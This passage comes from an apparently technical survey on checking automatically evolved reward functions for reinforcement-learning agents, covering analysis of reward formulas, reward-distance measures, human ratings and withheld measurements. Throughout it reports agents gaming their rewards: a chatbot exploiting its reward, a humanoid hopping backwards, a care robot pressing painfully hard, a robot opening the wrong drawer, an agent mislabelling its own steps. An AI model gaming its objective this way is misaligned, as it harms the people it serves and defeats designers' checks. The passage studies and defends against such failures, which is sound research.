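| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Formula alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Formula, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Formula, $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Using the formula alone was disastrous in all four cases. With the $\chi^2$ penalty, the agents achieved more than 80% of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and with insulin, but only about 11% in the epidemic. The epidemic's formula leaves out political cost, and keeping the agent close to familiar behaviour prevents the worst outcomes but doesn't supply the missing information. For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties' results was smaller than the variation between runs.

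These results overstate how well both penalties would work in practice, because each figure uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. Designers who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way. The theory gives the right strength if they know the correlation $r$, but estimating $r$ requires someone to judge the base policy's behaviour against the goal. A rough estimate may be enough, since the $\chi^2$ penalty worked reasonably well over a wide range of strengths.

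The tests also show how hard it is to find a true reward to test against. The cell for a chatbot trained on the true reward is empty because, with enough training, the chatbot exploited that reward too. In the insulin task, Laidlaw and colleagues treat the patient's health as the goal and the cost of insulin as the faulty formula. Pan and colleagues had treated cost as the goal and health risk as the faulty formula, so an agent that fails one experiment might pass the other.

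For an evolved objective, the base policy could be an agent that was trained on a hand-written reward and that people have watched and found acceptable. The penalty then limits what the search can achieve. The theorem does not cover an agent that does something the base policy never does, and a new and better way of working would be as unfamiliar as an exploit.

### Treating the formula as evidence

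An agent can also treat its reward as a clue to what its designers want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't account for it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into lava if that route is shorter.

Their main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. In symbols, the probability that a designer with goal $G$ writes formula $R$ is

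$$P(R \mid G) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, G(\pi_R)\big)$$

where $\pi_R$ is the policy that $R$ produces in the training environment, $G(\pi_R)$ is how well that policy serves the goal, and $\beta$ is larger for a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then turns this around to give the probability of each possible goal, given the formula. Goals that would have led to the same choice of formula keep the same relative probabilities as before.

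Suppose a warehouse has no people in it when its designers settle on $d - 2(1+c)$. The formula gives near misses with people a weight of zero. The designers might actually be willing to give up 0, 1 or 6 deliveries to avoid a near miss, and the formula would have worked equally well in the empty warehouse in all three cases. If the three cases were equally likely beforehand, they are still equally likely after the formula works there.

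The cart then moves to a warehouse with people, where a new route gains three deliveries for each near miss. The route is worth 3, 2 or −3, depending on the penalty for a near miss. The average is about 0.67, so a cart that maximises average value takes the route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the agent plan for the worst of the plausible goals. A cart that plans this way avoids the route because it could be worth −3.

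"Inverse Reward Design" tested robots in a grid world called Lavaland, where the training maps had no lava and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that inferred the intended goal from the reward and planned for the worst case entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors had always agreed in training but disagreed about lava, because the robots headed for a target that both sensors detected.

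In a harder version, the robots had no direct measurement of terrain, only 50 numbers whose distribution depended on it. The method still worked well when the designer's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. It did less well when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The method then had to infer the goal from behaviour planned using those labels, which was harder because the labels are not a linear function of the 50 numbers.

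A robot that avoids everything its designers didn't consider also avoids good things, such as a pot of gold. The worst case depends on what the robot compares a route with, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to try several comparisons to find one that worked. They suggest that the robot should eventually use its uncertainty to ask the designers questions.

The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out what other formulas the designers could have written and how well each would have performed. The method can find only goals among its candidates, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only weighted sums. For an evolved formula with products, ratios and gates, the set of candidates would probably be much larger, and many of them would fit the training environments equally well.

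The main difficulty for evolved objectives is the assumption about the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes a designer who knows the goal implicitly and approximately solves the reward design problem for it. Here an evolutionary search solves that problem for $F$ instead. Inferring a goal from the winning formula would mostly recover $F$, which the designers already have. The designers chose $F$, the measured quantities and the training environments by hand, so those are the evidence about $G$. An agent that reasoned from them could at least recognise a situation that none of the training environments contained.

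## What can be checked by analysing the formula?

An evolved formula is usually short enough to examine on paper before anyone trains or deploys a final agent, and this can reveal faults that testing an agent would miss. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a reward that ranks A first but puts C above B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A, so its behaviour looks right. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least. Comparing the rewards for B and C beforehand would have exposed the problem.

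### Simplifying the formula

One basic check is to find which measurements can affect a formula's value. The reward that Sheikh and colleagues published for PixelCopter, a game about steering a helicopter past blocks, shows why this check is useful. The formula takes eight inputs: the helicopter's position $s_0$ and velocity $s_1$, its distances to the floor $s_2$ and the ceiling $s_3$, the horizontal distance to the next block $s_4$, the heights of the block's top $s_5$ and bottom $s_6$, and the agent's action $s_7$.

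Sheikh and colleagues don't claim that the formula is interpretable, but they say it appears to rely on trigonometric functions of the positions. They print it as a short program and define the operators in an appendix. They don't simplify it, but their definitions are enough to do so:

| Quantity | How the program calculates it | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | the smaller of $\tan(\cos s_4)$ and $\cos s_3$ | −1.56 to 1 |
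| $x_1$ | $-\lvert s_7 - p \rvert$ | 0 or less |
| $q$ | the largest of $1$, $s_2$, $s_7$, $s_0 s_6$, $s_5(s_6-1)$ and $-\lvert 1 - s_4 \rvert$ | 1 or more |
| $x_2$ | $q/10$ if $s_0$ is negative, otherwise $s_7^2$ | 0 or more |
| $z$ | 1 if $x_1 = x_2$, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Reward | the smaller of $s_7/10$ and $z$ | |

Since $x_1$ is never positive and $x_2$ is never negative, they can be equal only if both are 0. But $q/10$ is at least 0.1, so $x_2$ can be 0 only if $s_7$ is 0. In that case the reward is the smaller of 0 and $z$, which is 0 whatever $z$ is. For every other action $z$ is 0, and the reward is the smaller of $s_7/10$ and 0. The whole program therefore reduces to

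$$R = \min\left(\frac{s_7}{10},\, 0\right)$$

None of the seven measurements of the game affects the reward. The action affects it only if the action's number is negative. Sheikh and colleagues don't say how the program numbers the actions. If it uses 0 and 1, a common convention for two actions, the reward is always 0 and the agent can't learn anything from it. If one action has the number −1, the agent loses 0.1 whenever it takes that action, wherever the helicopter is.

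This is odd, because the symbolic-reward learners reached the maximum score in PixelCopter without help. The printed program may contain a mistake, or it may come from one of the weaker learners. The learner may also have learned to play under an earlier tree, since LISR's published algorithm has no step that resets a policy when its tree changes. Whatever the explanation, this formula is poor evidence that LISR discovers useful objectives.

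The formula has 22 operations, while Curiosity's neural networks have 5,634 parameters. It is short enough to simplify by hand, but not easy to understand at a glance. A program can also look for measurements that have no effect by changing one input at a time in a few thousand recorded situations and checking whether the reward ever changes. Algebra is more reliable when the formula is simple enough, because the program can miss a branch that matters only in rare situations. Gulčíková's penalty on nearly constant formulas would probably have caught this one during the search.

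### Bounds

If a formula does depend on its measurements, one can calculate the highest and lowest rewards it gives to different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues recommend inspecting automatically generated rewards before deployment, and their household formulas are easy to check in this way. One of them was

$$g_1 + g_2 \cdot \frac{g_3}{2} - \frac{g_4}{3}$$

where $g_1$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the others are average step scores, between 0 and 1, for the first, middle and last third of a run.

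A failed run earns at most 0.5, when $g_2$ and $g_3$ are 1 and $g_4$ is 0. A successful run earns at least about 0.667, when $g_4$ is 1 and either $g_2$ or $g_3$ is 0. Every success therefore earns more than every failure, but the smallest gap is only about 0.17. If the formula had contained $g_3$ instead of $g_3/2$, a failed run could have earned 1.0, more than some successful ones.

A program can do this calculation by trying all 16 combinations of 0 and 1. That is enough here because the reward changes at a constant rate with each measurement when the others are fixed, so its highest and lowest values occur at the ends of the ranges. For a formula such as $g_2(1-g_2)$, which peaks at $g_2 = 0.5$, the program would also have to check values between 0 and 1.

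Here is the same check for three formulas from one of Cheng and colleagues' searches, with the brackets multiplied out:

| Formula | Most for a failure | Least for a success | Agent's success rate in validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1 + 0.5g_2g_3 - 0.33g_4$ | 0.50 | 0.67 | 85.9% and 89.8% |
| $g_1 + 0.5g_2 + 0.25g_3 + 0.125g_4 + 0.0625$ | 0.94 | 1.06 | 87.5% to 89.3% |
| $g_1 + 0.2g_2 + 0.6g_3 - 5g_4 - 5$ | −4.2 | −9.0 | 89.8% |

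The third formula fails the check. An agent that completes the task and passes every late check earns at most −8.2, while one that fails the task can earn −4.2. Yet the agent trained on this formula tied for the best success rate among the programs that Cheng and colleagues list. This is probably because the agent labels its own actions, so it can complete the task and mislabel its last few steps, which earns −3.2, the highest reward available.

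A formula that fails the check can therefore still lead to success. The penalty would do more harm if it applied to something the task required, such as using energy, because the agent could then avoid the penalty only by giving up on the task.

The three formulas have almost the same success rates, but their weights on $g_4$ are −0.33, 0.125 and −5. The fitness score evidently did little to determine even the sign of this weight, so we can't conclude from a negative weight in an evolved formula that correct late steps are harmful.

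In the mathematics experiments, this check would have taken a minute and given a reason to distrust the plain average of the four measurements. Under that average, a response with a wrong final answer earns 0.75 if it puts that answer in the required box, includes step markers and mentions the right answer somewhere. A response with a correct final answer but no box or step markers earns only 0.5. Training on this average lowered accuracy on competition problems.

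For longer formulas, a program can use interval arithmetic, which replaces each measurement by its range and computes the range of each part of the formula, working up the tree. The true values always lie within the resulting bounds, but the bounds can be much too wide. If $g$ lies between 0 and 1, for example, interval arithmetic puts $g - g$ between −1 and 1, because it treats the two terms as independent. It also wouldn't show that the PixelCopter reward is constant when the actions are 0 and 1, since that depends on $s_7$ having the same value everywhere in the formula.

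### Crashing and staying parked

Driving has more outcomes to compare than success and failure. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving agents. They studied ten closely, in most cases writing to the researchers for missing details. They drew up eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first four shows a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

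| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a particular way of driving, without a guarantee that this is harmless? |
| 2. Order of preference | If people agree that one run is better than another, does the reward rank them the same way? |
| 3. Tolerance of risk | How likely can a bad outcome be before the reward favours not trying? |
| 4. Loopholes | Does the reward encourage an undesirable pattern seen in trained agents? |
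| 5. Missing measurements | Does the reward leave out a result that people care about? |
| 6. Redundant measurements | Do two terms count the same result? |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designers tune the reward to improve the agents' performance? |
| 8. Incomplete description | Have they reported the whole reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and when a run ends? |

An evolved objective fails the seventh check by definition. It usually fails the first too, because search tends to favour terms that help an agent learn. When a reward includes shaping, Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately and reporting both the shaped and the true reward. An evolutionary search already has a separate measure, the fitness score, so the other checks can apply to that score as well as to the formula.

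Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used shaping and two more arguably did. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Of the eight papers with shaping that were studied closely, none separated the shaping from the true reward.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashes the higher return.

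The third check adds a successful trip and asks what probability of success, $p$, would make driving and staying parked equally good:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Here $G$ is the total reward for a run. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example with returns of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Solving for $p$ gives 5/6, so under this reward driving is worthwhile even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. If a full trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway through, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. To require 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be about 100,000 instead of 50.

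Knox and colleagues made the same conversion for the published rewards and compared the results with American accident figures. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would accept a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing game, and they note that real-world standards don't apply to it.)

Knox and colleagues accept the objection that a huge penalty for crashing could teach an inexperienced agent never to move. They suggest starting with an agent that already drives reasonably well, or using a small penalty at first and gradually raising it to its true value.

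The comparison used undiscounted returns, which can change the result. Suppose a car earns 1 per step for 100 steps and then loses 150 in a crash. Its total is −50, worse than staying parked. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 100 steps add about 63 and the crash subtracts about 55, so the total is about 8, better than staying parked. The comparison is therefore worth repeating with the discount factor used in training.

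Knox and colleagues suggest testing for a loophole by taking a recorded run with the undesirable behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two runs. For a robot arm that hovers beside a cube, the altered run could end with the arm lifting the cube. If the hovering run has the higher return, the formula probably has a loophole.

A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these manual checks. It describes them as difficult to apply in a domain as complex as driving, because nobody can check by hand for every undesirable behaviour a reward might encourage. The comparisons can only find faults in situations someone has thought of.

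### Ranking recorded runs

An evolutionary search produces many recorded runs, so a program can make such comparisons in bulk. CARD rejects a reward before training if the reward fails to rank stored successful runs above failed ones. This check takes far less computation than a training run.

But the check depends on the label "successful", so it misses whatever the task's score misses. Comparisons by people can cover parts of the intended goal that the score omits.

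The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced, measures how well a reward agrees with such comparisons. A person compares pairs of runs, and a program calculates which run in each pair has the higher return under the reward. The coefficient is

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which they agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ those that are tied only for the person. Without ties this is Kendall's $\tau$, which runs from −1 to 1. If the reward is constant and the person has no ties, both $P+Q$ and $Y_0$ are zero and the coefficient is undefined.

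In the driving example, Muslimani and colleagues add a gamble that leads to a successful trip nine times in ten and a crash otherwise. Its expected return is 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The reward's ranking matches the person's on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. This may look fairly good even though the one mistake is about whether to risk a crash, because the coefficient counts every pair equally. The individual disagreements are therefore worth looking at too.

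The warehouse formulas show how the coefficient could reduce the number of training runs needed. Suppose a manager ranks the brisk cart first, then the careful, hurried and parked carts. Ranking them by the number of undamaged parcels gives the same order.

| Formula | Coefficient | Fitness after training (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| $d/e$ | −0.33 | 0 |
| $d - 0.1e$ | 0.33 | 14 |
| $d - 0.1(1+c)$ | 0.33 | 14 |
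| $d/(1+c)$ | 0.67 | 16 |
| $d - 2(1+c)$ | 1 | 18 |

The coefficient puts the formulas in the same order as the fitness scores, without training any carts. It works well here because the four runs include everything the cart can learn. If a cart could also make 20 deliveries with 2.5 collisions, leaving 17.5 undamaged parcels, the manager would presumably rank it above the careful cart. The last formula ranks it below the careful cart, so that formula's coefficient would fall to 0.8.

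The choice of runs therefore matters. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including very different kinds of behaviour, and took their runs from agents partly trained on different rewards. An evolutionary search already has such agents. In the Hungry-Thirsty world, coefficients based on 12 runs correlated strongly with those based on 1,200, but a more complicated environment may need more runs.

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change its coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping doesn't either, if the runs are infinitely long and both runs in each pair start from the same distribution of states. In a short clip, the final state's potential still contributes to the return, so harmless shaping can change the ranking.

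#### Experiments with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. They gave eleven practitioners descriptions of the Hungry-Thirsty world and an expert's ranking of 12 runs, then asked them several times to pick the better of two reward functions. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. Their average rating of the mental workload, on a seven-point scale, fell from 3.19 with the functions alone to 1.96 with the coefficients and 1.83 with the chart as well.

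The "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, so the coefficient showed participants how well each function agreed with the measure later used to judge their choice. The experiment shows that people find it hard to judge even a table of four numbers by eye and that a summary helps. It doesn't test whether the coefficient can reveal that a score is faulty.

A follow-up by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task. Eleven practitioners had to choose eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land on a pad. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and chosen the better landing in each. All the participants saw 15 of these pairs, along with the returns under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient, which changed whenever they adjusted a weight.

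Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% of the time in the group without it. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test, but the groups were tiny. The group without the coefficient had five people, and its average was 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, so one person's reward must have worked nearly every time and the other four almost never. If one more person's reward had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled.

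Even with the coefficient, people changed the weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also developed a way to fit a reward automatically, by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two runs, $G$ is the return, and $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first run and −1 if they preferred the second. The function $\tanh$ rises from −1 to 1, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the rise more like a sharp step.

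R* fits its constants with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a pair labelled the wrong way round can have a very large influence if the returns are far apart. The $\tanh$ function limits the influence of any one pair. In three simulated control tasks, rewards fitted with $\tanh$ did at least as well as those from the usual Bradley–Terry fit.

Designers could use the same method to refit the constants in an evolved formula, as long as they set aside some comparisons to check the result.

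### EPIC

A program can also compare two reward functions directly, without asking people to rank runs. Two rewards can have very different values and still lead to the same best policies, so simply subtracting one from the other doesn't work. The EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance, introduced by Gleave and colleagues, removes differences due to potential-based shaping and scale before comparing them.

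To remove shaping, it replaces each reward by a canonical form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The transition from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ is the one being scored. $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action, drawn independently from distributions that the designers choose. Now add a shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, and let $m$ be the average potential of a random state. The four terms in the formula change by

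$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + \big[\gamma^2 m - \gamma\Phi(s')\big] + \big[\Phi(s) - \gamma m\big] + \big[\gamma m - \gamma^2 m\big] = 0$$

so the canonical form stays the same.

The second step compares the two canonical forms on a sample of transitions. If $\rho$ is their correlation, the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Geometrically, $D$ is half the root-mean-square distance between the two canonical rewards after both are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared difference between them is then $2 - 2\rho$, and $D$ is half the square root of that. Because of the rescaling, doubling all the rewards doesn't change $D$.

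A distance of 0.2 gives $1 - \rho = 2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.08$, so the correlation is 0.92. A distance of 0.3 means a correlation of 0.82. Uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, and exactly opposite ones are 1 apart.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

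$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where $G_A$ is the return under $R_A$ and $\lVert R_A \rVert_2$ measures the size of the rewards. $K$ is large if the policies often make transitions that are rare in the sample, and the guarantee fails if they make transitions that the sample can't contain at all.

The guarantee holds even in environments where nobody has tested an agent, as long as the sample covers the transitions there. But for realistic distances it is often too weak to be informative. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. For a distance of 0.2, the bound is at least 320, even when $K$ is 1, its smallest possible value.

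#### DARD and STARC

The canonical form also uses rewards for impossible transitions, because it pairs states at random. If a cart can't jump from one end of the warehouse to the other, the reward for that jump is irrelevant, yet it affects the distance. Wulfe and colleagues' Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), from 2022, addresses this by using a model of the environment to generate realistic next states. This is particularly useful for neural-network rewards, whose values can be arbitrary on transitions unlike those in their training data. However, the distance then depends on how good the model is.

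Another weakness is that large differences in reward can be irrelevant to the agent's choices. Suppose a cart chooses between a left and a right route, and a coin toss then raises or lowers the reward by 1,000 on either route. One reward function gives an extra 1 for going left, and the other gives an extra 1 for going right. The coin toss dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance between the two functions is only about 0.0005, even though the best policy under either function is the worst under the other.

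*STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC's own guarantee still holds in the example, because the rewards are so large that the bound allows a much bigger loss. STARC distances instead use the environment's transition probabilities to standardise a reward, so the coin toss averages out and the two functions are as far apart as possible. But designers have to know the transition probabilities, and a distance calculated for one warehouse may not apply to another.

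According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), calculating EPIC's canonical form exactly requires every transition, so it is feasible only in small environments. In larger ones, a program has to estimate it from a sample of transitions. EPIC also applies to rewards for single transitions, but the evolved worm formula depends on how long ago the bird last took an action, so the state would have to include that history. DERL's household formulas score a whole run at once and would need a different comparison.

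#### Distance from the reference reward

All these methods need a second reward function for comparison. In benchmarks, the obvious choice is the hand-written reference reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the EPIC distance between the reference reward and the best reward from each round of four reward-design methods: Eureka, RDA, CARD and the method for Gran Turismo. Each method ran for five rounds on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and four MuJoCo tasks, with ten random seeds.

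On Meta-World, the distance from the reference reward was about 0.2 for rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD, about 0.3 for those from the Gran Turismo method, and 0.65 for random rewards. On MuJoCo, the methods' distances ranged from 0.3 to 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. The language model's rewards therefore resembled the reference rewards much more than chance would explain, even though the model never received them. Part of the resemblance may come from its training data, since the benchmarks are public.

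Over the five rounds on Meta-World, the average distance rose slightly for all four methods, by at most 0.06. The distance rose significantly in ten of the 40 combinations of method and task and fell significantly in one. On MuJoCo, the average distance rose by 0.06 for Eureka and 0.08 for RDA and stayed about the same for the Gran Turismo method. It fell by 0.10 for CARD, mainly because CARD's first rewards on two tasks had been little better than random.

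The distances also barely predicted how well a reward trained an agent. Their rank correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo, although on individual tasks it was as strong as 0.4, positive or negative. One reason may be that the transitions came from a policy that was already competent, so the distances compare rewards during a successful run. They don't cover the rewards for an untrained agent's first attempts, or for an arm hovering beside a cube. A reward that differs from the reference only in those situations could have a distance of zero.

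An exact match with the reference reward proves little if that reward is faulty. The reference reward for scratching an itch would give a good score to a robot that pressed painfully hard on the patient's arm, and so would a formula at distance zero from it. A large distance doesn't prove that the formula is faulty, since the difference may compensate for a learner's limits.

When there is no trustworthy reference, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards that come from different methods or data. A large group of similar rewards is more likely to be correct, because several methods arrived at the same result. That argument is much weaker for formulas from one evolutionary search, because they share ancestors and were selected using the same fitness score. They can therefore agree because they inherited the same mistake.

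## What can be checked by watching trained agents?

A formula determines how much reward each behaviour earns, but not which behaviour a particular learner will find, so someone has to train an agent and watch what it does. Cheng and colleagues' formula with a heavy penalty on late steps failed a simple check done on paper, yet its agent succeeded as often as any other. Conversely, terms that look sensible sometimes train a robot to get a high score by flailing.

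By watching an agent, people can also check parts of the intended goal that nobody has written down. Most people can tell that a robot is walking badly without having a formula for a good walk.

### Ratings by two people

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested how well benchmark scores match what people see. Two of its authors watched 257 clips of agents trained by the methods it compares, without knowing which method produced each clip. They rated completion (whether the agent did the task) and, for most clips, naturalness (whether it did the task the way they expected), both on five-point scales. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores for the same clips, both rescaled from 0 to 1.

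| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average completion rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (patient care) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations have different causes. On the care tasks, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark did because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, and at that camera distance they often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching its target. On the humanoid tasks, people gave much lower ratings because the benchmark rewarded upright forward movement that they didn't regard as walking. The benchmark scores are therefore probably more accurate for the care tasks, and the human ratings for the humanoid tasks.

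Where both raters saw the same clip, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion (24 clips) and 0.54 for naturalness (17 clips). With so few clips, the true correlation for naturalness could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8 by a standard approximation, so the study doesn't establish how much harder naturalness is to agree on. But each rater was also less consistent about naturalness. When raters saw a clip a second time, the correlation between their first and second ratings was 0.91 for completion and 0.71 for naturalness.

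HumanoidBench was an exception, since 70 of its 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in all 73. Of the 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A high score on this reward is therefore no evidence of a normal walk. The ratings don't show that a high score made a policy less natural, though, because nearly all the low-scoring policies looked unnatural too.

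### Scripted policies

An unnatural gait can have two causes that look the same on video. The reward function may give that gait a high score, or it may score normal walking much higher but the learner may have got stuck before finding it.

*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, reproduces both causes in a small world with pits. With a reward of 5 for falling into a pit, the best policy avoids pits, but the agent went to one because it hadn't trained enough. With a reward of 20, the best policy is to go to the nearest pit, and all ten training runs found it. The exercise's designers at first mistook the case with a reward of 5 for reward hacking.

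In a world that small, a program can calculate the best policy and settle the question. That isn't feasible for a humanoid, but one can write the suspicious behaviour by hand and measure how much reward it earns. The BIRD researchers scripted one policy that hops while facing backwards and another that rocks in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the high-scoring learned policies. Nobody trained the scripted policies, so their scores must come from how the reward is defined, not from a quirk of training. For walking, the reward multiplies terms for upright posture, forward speed and low effort, none of which depends on which way the robot is facing.

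The scripts don't show that hopping is the best policy under this reward. A normal walk might earn more, even if hopping earns enough that a learner can settle on it. Scripting or recording a normal walk and comparing its return with the agents' returns would test this. If the walk earned far more than anything the agents learned, a better learner might be enough to fix the problem, but if it earned no more, the reward would have to change.

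The fault also affects the search. Most of the methods in the comparison used this reference reward as their fitness score on the humanoid tasks, so they did not penalize a formula for training a robot to hop.

### Measurements kept out of the search

Another test is to record quantities that appear in neither the formula nor the fitness score. A search tends to produce good values for whatever it selects on, so those values are weak evidence about the rest of the intended goal. The additional quantities are better evidence because the search did not select on them. If one of them gets worse while the fitness score improves, the agent may be raising its score in a way that harms something the designers care about.

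Recording a quantity separately can be useful even when the score already includes it. The reference reward for scratching an itch included terms for contact force, yet the robot that pressed painfully hard on the patient's arm scored well on it. That robot scored badly on the benchmark's separate reward representing the patient's preferences. An average of the force readings could have hidden the problem. If a robot presses with 5 newtons for 999 steps and 3,000 newtons for one, the average is only about 8 newtons, so designers should record the highest value too.

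*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used withheld measurements to test learned visual rewards, which are neural networks that score a robot's behaviour from camera images and an instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Luo and colleagues trained it on different rewards and read the outcome from the simulator's internal state, which the rewards never received. They counted successes and wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of runs and made a wrong-object failure in 14.1%.

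| Reward used in training | Change in successes (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer (visual) | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B (visual) | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Someone who checked only the success rate would have concluded that all three rewards worked. The last row is a control, showing that the same learner could improve at the task without opening the wrong drawer more often. The problem also appeared on a real robot, in 120 trials for each kind of policy. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

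A withheld measurement can reveal only what someone thought to measure. It also stops being an independent check once designers use it to choose between formulas, as a held-out environment does.

### Longer training and stronger learners

A formula can pass every test at the end of a short training run and fail later, as the omitted-quantity example showed. Designers can check for this by training agents on the finalist formulas for much longer than the search did, or with a larger network, and plotting the formula's value, the fitness score and the withheld measurements during training. If the formula's value keeps rising while the others fall, the formula is unsafe to optimise that far.

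In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on a vision-language model's yes-or-no verdicts earned more and more predicted reward on a nut-assembly task without ever completing it. The problem in the drawer experiment is harder to spot, because the robot's successes rose along with its wrong-object failures. A success curve alone would not have shown those failures, so it helps to plot each kind of failure separately.

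A comparison run with a trusted reward is useful here too, because more training can change an agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the formula. Luo and colleagues also checked whether the policies trained on Robometer had moved further from their starting point. Those policies ended about as far away as policies whose wrong-object failures hadn't increased.

These tests show only how agents behave up to the strength tested. Pan and colleagues found abrupt shifts, so the tests should include agents at least as strong as the one designers plan to use.

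A stronger learner can also make a poor formula look better. BIRD chose a modest learner for Meta-World because a stronger one solves several of its tasks under almost any reasonable reward. Comparing formulas therefore still requires a test with a weaker learner.

Training the finalists for longer takes a lot of computation, but designers have to do it only once. If a search trains 40 agents for a million steps each, training five finalists for ten million steps each takes more computation than the whole search.

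### Searching for bad behaviour that scores well

Longer training finds only the behaviour that a learner happens to drift towards. Designers can instead hold the formula fixed and search for policies that score well on it but badly on something else. One way is to train an agent to maximise

$$R(\pi) - \lambda Q(\pi)$$

where $R(\pi)$ is the policy's return under the formula, $Q(\pi)$ is a withheld measure of quality, and $\lambda$ sets how hard the search pushes for low quality.

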